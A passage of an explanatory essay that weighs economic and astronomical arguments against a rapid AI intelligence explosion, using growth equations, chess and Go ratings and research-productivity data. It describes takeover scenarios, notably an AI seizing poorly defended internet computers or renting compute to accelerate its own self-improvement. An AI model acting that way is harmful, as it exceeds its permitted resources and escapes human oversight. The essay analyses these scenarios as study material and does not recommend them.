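# Arguments against a rapid intelligence explosion from diminishing returns and from the observed universe

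## What is a rapid intelligence explosion, and what are the two arguments against it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI, each gain speeds up the next, and capability rises far beyond the human level. The process depends on recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI systems to design or train better ones, with or without human help. An explosion that takes only hours to months and centres on one system or project is called "foom", or a hard takeoff. Critics have raised two objections to foom. The economic objection is that research effort yields less and less progress as a field matures, so a self-improving AI ought to slow down. The astronomical objection is that we know of nothing that has ever consumed a star system, which would be surprising if runaway machine intelligence were easy to set off.

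The statistician Irving John Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make.

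Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably." Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by one unit, the successor designs one better by half a unit, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good required, but the total gain never reaches two units. Good's argument establishes that a better machine would follow, but not how much better it would be or how long it would take to build, and most of the later dispute is about those two questions.

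### Yudkowsky's claim that AI would "go FOOM"

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. Their blog posts later became a book, and the debate still has a kind of iconic status among transhumanists, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the same debate.

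Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability" at some point in AI development. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a sceptical blog post, quotes his definitions. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant a system far smarter than anything else around, able to quickly deliver technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule).

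Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared using AI to do AI research to reinvesting a bond's interest in more bonds instead of just holding the bond. Human brains stay much the same while they improve technology, but an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking changes the thing that does the improving. Yudkowsky thought this loop would either stall quickly or accelerate sharply. For progress to stay slow enough for people to follow, returns would have to diminish in exactly the right way, and he saw no reason to expect that. He thought the decisive change would come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, not merely its own source code.

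Yudkowsky also described how a slowly improving AI might speed up. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky allowed that a 10,000-fold increase in computing power might make the AI only ten times faster. Even with such steeply diminishing returns, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would run on the larger base of computing power. He compared this to piling up uranium, where a reaction that fizzles in a small heap sustains itself in a large one.

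The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a hard takeoff, or rapid intelligence explosion, as one that takes minutes, days or months. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an engineer's critique, uses days or hours and describes a takeoff that fast as possible but unlikely. Critics sometimes overstate how much Yudkowsky's position depends on a short timescale. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) measured time in the sequential steps of a two-gigahertz processor: roughly 10<sup>15</sup> in a week, 10<sup>17</sup> in two years and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He expected any explosion to be quick by human standards, but added that one lasting two years would still be enough for his argument. Showing that no AI could explode in a week would therefore leave much of his position unrefuted.

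Whether an intelligence explosion is local matters as much as whether it is fast. *New report*, the post announcing Yudkowsky's technical study *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), distinguishes a local explosion, or "foom", within one project from a global one across the whole economy. In the global case, many firms use AI to improve AI, copy one another's methods and buy the same chips, so progress across the industry may accelerate greatly without any one firm leaving the rest behind. In a local foom, one project uses its gains to make further gains faster than rivals can adopt them.

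Hanson pointed out that a foom's length and locality are connected. If it took two years and outsiders noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson and revisited some of his arguments in a 2018 essay. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

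### The two arguments in premise form

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of effort yields less improvement than the one before. *The Curve of Capability*, another LessWrong post, opens with a homely case. Its author added half a megabyte of memory to a computer in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to another one many years later. The later upgrade was some four thousand times larger and conferred about the same benefit, because each of them doubled what was there. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

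1. In nearly every field, each further unit of research effort yields less improvement than the one before.
2. AI research is no exception, and this holds when AI systems do the research.
3. The extra research effort that better AI supplies is not enough to make up for the falling yield.
4. Therefore a loop of AI improving AI slows down.

People who make the argument often leave out the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Effort can rise fast enough to make up for falling returns. Whether it does depends on how the two rates compare in the growth equation.

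*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and puts $5 million into research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than sixteen years to recover the outlay. Profits pay for research and research raises profits, but the gains are too small to produce explosive growth. The example shows that feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. Because the 3% is assumed, it leaves open whether AI research returns more than the money or time put into it.

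Yudkowsky gave an early reply to the argument that an intelligent designer makes the easy improvements first and then stalls on the hard ones. He asked why the easy improvements should run out at or below the level of the human brain rather than far above it. This is a fair question that shifts some of the burden of proof back to the sceptic, but it doesn't show that the easy improvements continue.

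The argument from the observed universe needs some vocabulary from astronomy. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where intelligent life could have arisen and the absence of any sign of it. A Dyson sphere is a swarm of structures round a star that captures a large share of its light and gives it off again as heat; it is the standard picture of what "consuming" a star would involve. The Great Filter, a term of Hanson's, is whatever step or steps make it very unlikely that dead matter ends up as a visibly expanding civilisation. With these in hand:

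1. If intelligence explosions were easy to set off, some would have happened elsewhere in the universe.
2. The resulting machines would have consumed star systems on a scale that our telescopes would notice.
3. We see no consumed star systems, as far as the astronomical surveys go.
4. Therefore intelligence explosions are rare or impossible, or they do not lead to the consumption of star systems.

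The conclusion is a list of alternatives with different implications for us. Explosions might be rare because they are hard to set off, even for a civilisation with computers and AI laboratories. They might also be rare because hardly any planet produces a civilisation with computers, in which case the Great Filter lies behind us and observations of the sky provide little evidence about AI. If explosions happen but do not lead to interstellar expansion, one on Earth remains entirely possible.

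A cruder version of the argument omits the alternatives. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with short replies from November 2011, includes the claim that if an explosion were possible, we would have seen one by now. The example comes from Rodgers, a technology executive, who compared technological singularities to extraterrestrial life, saying that if they were there, we would have seen them. The list's only reply is "Not true." That is correct as far as it goes, because something can be possible without having happened yet anywhere we can see.

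*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies the argument to Earth's history. It argues that no recursive process has ever spiralled completely out of control in the planet's billions of years, or the Earth would not still exist in its current form. However, very few processes in that history resemble an AI designing its successor. The post allows that AI could be the first to spiral out of control.

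### Kruel's post of 2011

Both arguments appear in Kruel (2011), *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, compiled it from earlier pieces on his own blog and published it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Other LessWrong posts were linking to it by mid-November 2011.

Kruel's central image is a searchlight. He suggested that intelligence helps find discoveries in the dark but does not itself contain them. A discovery that raises intelligence makes the light brighter, but the next discovery may also be further away than the last one was. An explosion would require the light's reach to grow much faster than the gaps between discoveries, and Kruel saw no reason to assume that it would.

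Suppose, using invented numbers, that the light at first reaches twice as far as it needs to, and that with each discovery its reach grows by 10% while the gap to the next discovery grows by 20%. After eight rounds, the next discovery is out of range. If the two percentages were reversed, the search would keep getting easier. We can't tell from the image which percentages are right, and Kruel acknowledged that "we simply don't know if intelligence is instrumental or quickly hits diminishing returns."

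He did give reasons to suspect the worse case. Much discovery depends on luck, he argued, and where little is known, a clever designer may have little advantage over blind evolution. Even Einstein needed earlier discoveries to build on. Improvement also takes computing power and time, so a perfectly rational AI might decide to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has, or to acquire better sensors instead. One reader of the post proposed a firmer argument based on the theory of computation. Designing circuits and managing memory involve problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method, so a machine redesigning itself might soon need steeply increasing amounts of computation. The same reader conceded that the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the general problem.

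One of Kruel's examples is out of date. He asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's program AlphaZero later did this, and learned Go the same way. But *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* stresses that AlphaZero trained on far more games of Go than any human expert plays in a lifetime, and that the whole world of Go is simple enough for a tiny network to model. AlphaZero's success therefore doesn't settle how hard discovery is in messier fields.

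Kruel used the Fermi paradox as evidence that did not depend on building an AI. He thought it supplied the only data available for testing ideas like the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because that is the only goal its designers gave it. If life is not unique to Earth, one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should be enough to leave traces that we might observe. We observe none, and in particular no paperclip maximisers using up the stars. Kruel inferred that AI with values hostile to ours might not be the most dangerous existential risk, but he did not infer that an explosion is impossible. Elsewhere in the post he doubted that the probability of an explosion is easily larger than 1%. A few months later, Kruel's *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) broke the case for AI risk into numbered premises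 that must all be true at once.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Doubts about a rapid intelligence explosion tend to conflate three claims: that it cannot start, that it would be slow, and that it would stop early. Kruel's post contains arguments for all three. An explosion would never start if the AI found that improving itself took too many resources. It would be slow if the AI lacked advanced nanotechnology, because the AI would have to buy shares in chip makers and wait for human factories. It would stop early if the next discovery were beyond the AI's reach.

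Diminishing returns bear most directly on speed. If each round of improvement takes longer than the last, the process will take more than hours or months, though AI may still end up far above the human level after fifty years. To show that an explosion cannot start, a sceptic has to show that returns will already be too low by the time AI systems can do the research. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* comes close to this position. It predicts no explosion when AI reaches the level of elite human researchers. AI at that level might double the pace of progress for some years, or might only maintain the existing pace. The paper leaves open whether AI well above that level would cause an explosion.

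Diminishing returns also don't imply a ceiling. Each doubling of a computer's memory helps about as much as the last, so the gains continue as long as someone can pay for another doubling. Progress would stop early only if it hit some other kind of limit, for instance in physics or in the supply of hardware. Yudkowsky accepted that such limits exist, but thought they would make no difference to his prediction if they lie very far above the level of the human brain.

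The lack of visible alien engineering bears on whether intelligence explosions start and how far they go, but hardly at all on how fast they are. A civilisation that took ten thousand years to get from its first AI to a Dyson sphere would look much the same through our telescopes as one that took a month, because both periods are tiny compared with the billions of years in which it could have happened. So if the absence of Dyson spheres is evidence against foom, it is equally strong evidence against slower progress to the same level of technology. An explosion could also stop before it produced anything astronomers could detect. An AI that compressed decades of technological progress into a few weeks, but never left the solar system, would still meet Yudkowsky's definition of foom.

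## When do diminishing returns stop a feedback loop, and when do they not?

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that lets research get harder while the research workforce grows. He was explaining ordinary economic growth, but several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from the same equation:

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ reflects the stepping-on-toes effect, in which adding researchers in parallel yields less than proportional progress because some of them duplicate each other's work. There is no loss at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.6 doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β reflects the fishing-out effect, which is how much harder improvements get to find as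 technology advances.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows for any β above zero. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, and if β is 0.8, about 1.7 times as long. This is the basic economic objection to foom, and it is correct when the number of researchers stays constant.

AI researchers are not a staff of constant size. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, the AI workforce is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

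dA/dt = δ C<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

Doubling A now doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. So with computing power fixed, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1.

Papers on this subject use the letter r for different quantities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This exponent and the r in other papers both pass 1 where λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. Ord also points out that A in this model measures efficiency, not intelligence. An accelerating loop of this kind is therefore a labour explosion, in which more and more research comes from AIs that need not be more intelligent than the first ones. He treats the model as something like a lower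 bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Two loops compared

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. The doubling times have a finite sum, so in the equation A reaches infinity after about seven and a half years. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.75, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about 21 months.

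| Total improvement in A | Time with β = 0.5 | Time with β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3.7 years | 10 years |
| Million-fold | 5.6 years | 50 years |
| Billion-fold | 6.5 years | 212 years |
| Infinite | 7.5 years | Never |

Ideas get harder to find, and parallel researchers get in each other's way, both when the feedback loop stops and when it continues. Showing that AI research has diminishing returns is therefore not enough to establish whether the loop will stop.

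The columns also diverge slowly at first. After a 32-fold improvement, the two loops are only about fourteen months apart, although one is heading for infinity and the other will take two centuries to improve a billion-fold.

Neither loop is fast enough to be a foom. In Jones's equation λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, so with fixed computing power each doubling takes more than half as long as the last. The time to infinity is therefore more than twice the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes six months, the explosion takes more than a year. An explosion lasting a few weeks would need a first doubling measured in weeks, or something the equation leaves out, such as Yudkowsky's AI suddenly taking over thousands of other computers.

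The numbers also cast doubt on Yudkowsky's claim that returns would have to diminish in exactly the right way for people to keep up. With λ held at 0.6, any β between 0.6 and 1 gives a thousand-fold improvement in somewhere between five and twenty-four years. The loop therefore neither stalls nor runs away across a fairly broad range of values.

All of this assumes that computing power stays fixed, which favours the sceptic. If computing power doubles every year, the loop with β = 0.8 speeds up a little and then settles at a steady doubling time of four months, instead of slowing to a crawl. Jones used the same mechanism, with a growing population in place of growing computing power, to explain why technology has grown exponentially even though ideas get harder to find. So an r below 1 slows the loop to a crawl only if computing power also stops growing.

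### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Singular growth is growth whose equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real AI to reach infinity. They expect the equation to fit for a while, perhaps over many orders of magnitude, and then to fail. Ord examines the conditions under which the equation has a singularity at all, and finds them more demanding than Jones's equation suggests.

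In Jones's equation, the speed of improvement is a power of A. Ord lets it be any function, dA/dt = f(A). A small step in A takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by f(A), so the total time for A to go from its starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If that integral is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A has a vertical asymptote (a date at which it goes to infinity). If the integral is infinite, A rises forever without reaching one.

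When the rate of improvement f(A) is a power of A, an exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any exponent above 1 gives a singularity, with A becoming infinite in finite time. The function f(A) = A log A falls between these cases. It grows faster than A, so improvement eventually outruns every exponential, but the integral of 1/f(A) diverges, so A stays finite at every date. Starting from A = 10, and with suitable units of time, A is about 500 after one unit, about 24 million after two and about 10<sup>20</sup> after three.

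Such a function could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord admits that this is a narrow zone and that a little fishing-out could easily move a real process outside it. But because the zone exists, rising growth rates do not prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than any exponential but never reach infinity.

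Measurements over a limited range can't settle whether a feedback loop will lead to an explosion, because whether the integral is finite depends on f(A) at arbitrarily high values of A. A loop that is slowing down now may accelerate later, or the reverse. Ord would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. But any measured value of r describes only the range it was measured over, and both sides want to know about AIs far outside that range.

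### Generation time

Differential equations describe improvement as continuous, but AI development happens in steps. Developers train a model, the model helps build the next one, and the next one can't contribute until it has been trained. The generation time is how long one of these cycles takes.

Ord shows that a fixed generation time rules out a vertical asymptote, however large the gains. The loop can run only finitely many times before any given date, and each run adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite. For example, if A starts at 1 and follows the very explosive growth rule f(A) = A<sup>2</sup>, with six months as the unit of time, continuous growth reaches infinity after six months. When each step takes six months, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after two and a half years, which is enormous but finite.

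The accelerating loop in the table changes in the same way. If we apply its growth rule every three months instead of continuously, A grows about two-million-fold in seven and a half years, by which time the continuous equation has gone to infinity.

A singularity therefore needs generation times that shrink towards zero quickly. If the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, there is no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. But if the first trip takes a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into two years. Ord proves that singular growth occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and A grows without bound. The gain per trip can even shrink, provided the gains still add up to infinity.

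In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a fast feedback loop. In his model, computers double in speed every two years until AIs running on them take over their design. The next doubling still takes two years, but the one after takes only one because the designers now think twice as fast. The next takes six months, and so on, so that the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord considers the model instructive but impractical. Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) has needed more and more engineers and money to keep going, and there are practical limits to how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

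He thinks that, in general, generation time probably can't fall below some minimum. The loops that feed AI progress vary widely in length. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, finding a better way to train a model takes months, and changing the software that surrounds a model and organises its work can take as little as seconds. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that repeatedly rewrites its surrounding software without changing the model itself will probably make some gains and then stop.

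If there is such a floor, and each trip improves A by a constant percentage, Ord finds it quite plausible that progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research, then becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, growth would be exponential again, at machine speed, until A nears some upper limit and levels off.

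This weakens the case for a literal singularity much more than the case for Good's intelligence explosion. Ord himself warns against taking comfort in it. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still happen every year.

### Felten's chess argument

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten made a more pessimistic case about the returns themselves on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess skill is usually measured on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 100 points above another can expect to score 64% of the points in their games. Felten observed that the ratings of chess programs had risen almost linearly for more than thirty years, even though the available computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had both grown exponentially.

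Felten considered what would happen if designing better machines were like chess, with the speed of improvement proportional to the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. An AI would then have to square its intelligence, for example from a thousand units to a million, to double its speed of improvement. Its intelligence would grow roughly like T log T, where T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten couldn't show that machine design is like chess, but as someone who had studied computational complexity he found it very plausible, and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

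Some of Felten's readers objected that the straight line came from the choice of scale. Elo points are logarithmic, and without the logarithm the same chess programs have been improving exponentially. Felten granted in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that the two scales give identical predictions about who will win, and that any straight line can be turned into an exponential by changing the scale. He defended Elo as the natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before anybody was arguing about AI, with classes of players spaced evenly at 200 points.

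The objectors could argue that the choice of scale is a convention and shouldn't matter that much, and the mathematics supports them. Growth like T log T on an Elo-like scale becomes T<sup>T</sup> on the exponentiated one, which is faster than any exponential. Ord notes more generally that whether AI progress counts as exponential often depends on the measure, but whether it has a singularity doesn't change when a measure is replaced by its logarithm. Felten's model has no singularity on either scale, but whether it describes slow progress depends on what a given number of points lets a machine do.

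Other changes of scale can make a small improvement look like a singularity. If a machine's success rate rises from 99% to 100%, the average number of tasks it completes between failures rises from about a hundred to infinity. Ord suggests that the time horizons published by METR, a research group that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, behave somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on a certain range of computer work but might still be poor at other things.

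The more direct reply to Felten is that Go programs also get diminishing returns from computing, yet some of them crossed the human range very quickly. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained from scratch without any human games, needed about three days. Yudkowsky, quoting someone else's estimate from memory, has said that it was roughly as good as a human player for about half an hour of its training. Logarithmic returns determine how much extra computing the next gain takes, but not how wide the human range is. If that range is a narrow band on a long scale, a machine can pass through it quickly even though its returns diminish throughout.

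This seems right, and it is enough to show that diminishing returns need not hold AI near the human level for long, but it is weaker support for a foom. The half hour is part of a single training run, which came after about five decades of research on computer Go. People designed AlphaGo Zero, and it did not redesign itself. The rules of Go also determine exactly who won each game, while most research has no such perfect test of success. And computer chess, with much the same kind of returns, had improved by only about 50 Elo points a year, or one of Felten's classes of player every four years.

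### Yudkowsky and Chalmers on the same question

Five years before Felten, Yudkowsky posed the question in general terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked how much more intelligence an AI gets back if it uses its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and he called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to distinguish an ordinary growing reaction from a violent one. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slower decay of fission products. With the same k and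 no dependence on late neutrons, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example also illustrates Ord's generation time, since the same gain per round can produce a gentle rise or a disaster depending on how long a round takes.

For AI, Yudkowsky described a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, in which AI speeds up the world economy without any one system running away, and an explosion with k far above 1. His fizzle starts from Felten's premise that returns are logarithmic. An AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it has log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more, and the sequence soon levels off. With w at a million and logarithms to base ten, the first return is 6 and reinvesting it adds less than 0.00001. Felten's AI, by contrast, keeps working and accumulating gains, so it improves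 forever, though slowly. The premise of logarithmic returns is therefore too vague to determine whether the loop stops or continues slowly.

Yudkowsky also read the chess record differently. More hardware gives an unchanged program only linear gains in rating. But Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, and a later program called Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on roughly a fifth of the computing power because its algorithms were better. A loop that improves algorithms might therefore have much better returns than one that only adds chips, although Felten would answer that his straight line already includes the improvement in algorithms.

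Yudkowsky's main positive evidence was human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't take a hundred-fold larger brain. Natural selection, which he considered a very inefficient designer, seems to have got steady or rising returns from improving brains. He inferred that a designer that could improve itself should do better still. A cautious reader might put less weight on this than he did, since he acknowledged that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns. We also have only one such lineage to study, and we would not be here to study it if it had stalled.

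He rejected the search for a single law. Some processes on his long list grow exponentially, some linearly and some hardly at all, and picking a favourite tells us little about AI. This applies equally to Felten's chess programs and the Go programs.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the explosion depends on a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can build one that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on. Chalmers notes that it might fail, for example if a 10% gain led to a 5% gain and that to a 2.5% gain. If the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21% above the starting point.

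The thesis guarantees less speed than it seems to. Chalmers thought of superintelligence as, say, a hundred times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that level takes 49 generations, which is about four years at one month per generation and nearly twenty-five at six months. Chalmers was content with decades, so the slower figure fits his view, but it is not a rapid intelligence explosion.

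David Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to his argument for an intelligence explosion. He answered that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who was not enormously more capable than an average person but designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. He added that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

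The Turing example is weak support for such a strong thesis. It compares what two people produced once, but the thesis is that the advantage repeats over dozens of generations while the problems get harder. Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers's growth assumptions lack adequate support, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that paper notes how briefly Chalmers defends the thesis.

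Drew McDermott, an early critic of Chalmers, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements converges to a limit. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators with the same main title as his 2010 paper, Chalmers answered that he had defined each step to have a minimum size, so the steps could not keep shrinking. This answers the logical objection but leaves open the factual question of whether steps of that size will remain available. Chalmers agreed that his argument may largely depend on that question, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had taken it up.

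### How high is the ceiling?

Every real growth process levels off eventually. Bacteria run out of food, and so exponential growth turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve. The standard equation for such a curve takes exponential growth and subtracts a small term that becomes important only later:

dA/dt = kA − kA<sup>2</sup>/K

Growth stops when A reaches the ceiling, K. Suppose K is a million times the starting level. When A has risen a hundred-thousand-fold, its growth rate has fallen by only 10%. Until then, people would have noticed almost no sign of the ceiling. All exponentials turn into S-curves, but we can't tell from this whether AI will stop slightly above us or far above us. To rule out an intelligence explosion, a sceptic needs a reason to think that the ceiling is low.

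Skill at chess has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Princeton CITP reports research that estimates perfect play at a rating of around 3,600. The best programs of early 2018 were already at 3,400 or 3,500, and Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years. But this ceiling left plenty of room above the best human. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, was some 900 points below it, and would be expected to score about one point in 180 games against a perfect player.

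Yudkowsky and Chalmers both thought it would be strange if intelligence in general had less room than that. Yudkowsky pointed out that people do badly at tasks that are trivial for a computer (most of us cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads). Chalmers found it unlikely that evolution had happened to stop close to an upper bound. These are reasonable arguments against a natural limit at the human level, but they don't apply to limits that come from how a particular AI works.

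Ord lists several ceilings that a feedback loop could hit. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics allows, and neural networks far below what better algorithms could do with the same chips. The loop may also stall earlier because of some limitation in the AI that started it. The supply of training data and feedback looks most likely to impose a low ceiling. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Where answers can't be checked automatically, an AI with unlimited computing power might still improve very little, so a loop could produce rapid progress in checkable subjects while the AI remained mediocre in the rest.

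## How general are diminishing returns?

The premise that returns diminish in nearly every field rests mainly on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Bloom, Charles Jones (of the growth equation) and two other economists. They studied computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy as a whole, and found ideas getting harder to find "everywhere we look." Their 2017 working paper describes the measurements in detail.

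They define research productivity as a field's percentage growth divided by its number of researchers. If 100 researchers once improved a product by 2% a year, and it now takes 200 to achieve the same 2%, research productivity has halved. For many fields they had only spending figures, so they divided spending by the earnings of a highly educated worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

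The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The estimated fall depends on whose research is included. It is 8-fold in the most conservative version and 352-fold if only Intel and its rival AMD are included.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
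|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

For the two diseases, the economists measured research effort by the number of published clinical trials and results by years of life saved. For the whole economy, they measured results by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The whole-economy figure matters because improvements to each technology might run out while new technologies keep replacing old ones, as electric power followed steam. If new fields had fully made up for exhausted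 ones, research productivity across the economy would have held steady.

"Everywhere" is a slight exaggeration, even on this evidence. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies Bloom and colleagues examined, but not all. For cotton, it rose by 1.3% a year when they included research on pests and weeds. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and the economists suggested that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. A young field such as AI could still be in its easier phase.

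### Is percentage growth a fair standard?

Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. Their critics think this concession is significant. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues assumed that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage. The yearly gain in transistors was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, but the number of researchers was only 18 times larger. On this definition, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold.

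Guzey and colleagues also found the definition inconsistent. Crop yields and life expectancy have both risen roughly in a straight line, but the economists measured gains in crop yields in percentages and gains in life expectancy in years. The figure for the whole economy relies on total factor productivity, which may be a poor measure of technological progress. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years.

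The critics also showed that four adjustments to the chip data, such as allowing for talented people moving from semiconductors into software, could turn the 18-fold fall into a twofold rise. They don't believe this result, and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. They say nobody has good enough measures of innovation to know whether ideas are getting harder to find.

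Constant percentage growth is a demanding standard for judging the health of science. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why it should be the benchmark, and an OECD chapter on the debate treats the choice of metric as central to the dispute. But it is a reasonable standard for an intelligence explosion, which needs growth at least that fast. If a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth, an explosion needs a source of additional researchers.

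A feedback loop depends on how much harder research gets with each doubling of the technology, and this varies enormously between fields. Chips went through about 21 doublings while research productivity fell 18-fold, so each doubling made the next one only about 14% harder. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues put the fishing-out effect β at 3.1, so each doubling made further growth more than eight times harder. Crop yields about doubled between 1960 and 2015, and for corn seed, most of that doubling happened while research productivity fell 52-fold, as the table shows.

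Chips are therefore a poor example for a sceptic about foom, even though they are the standard example of diminishing returns. If every doubling of chip density also doubled the supply of research labour, a 14% increase in difficulty per doubling would hardly slow the loop. The returns parameter r would be about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Denser chips don't design their successors, and twice the transistors may yield much less than twice the useful research. But a sceptic has to argue for that separately, because the falling productivity of chip researchers doesn't establish it.

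### Thorstad's case for scepticism

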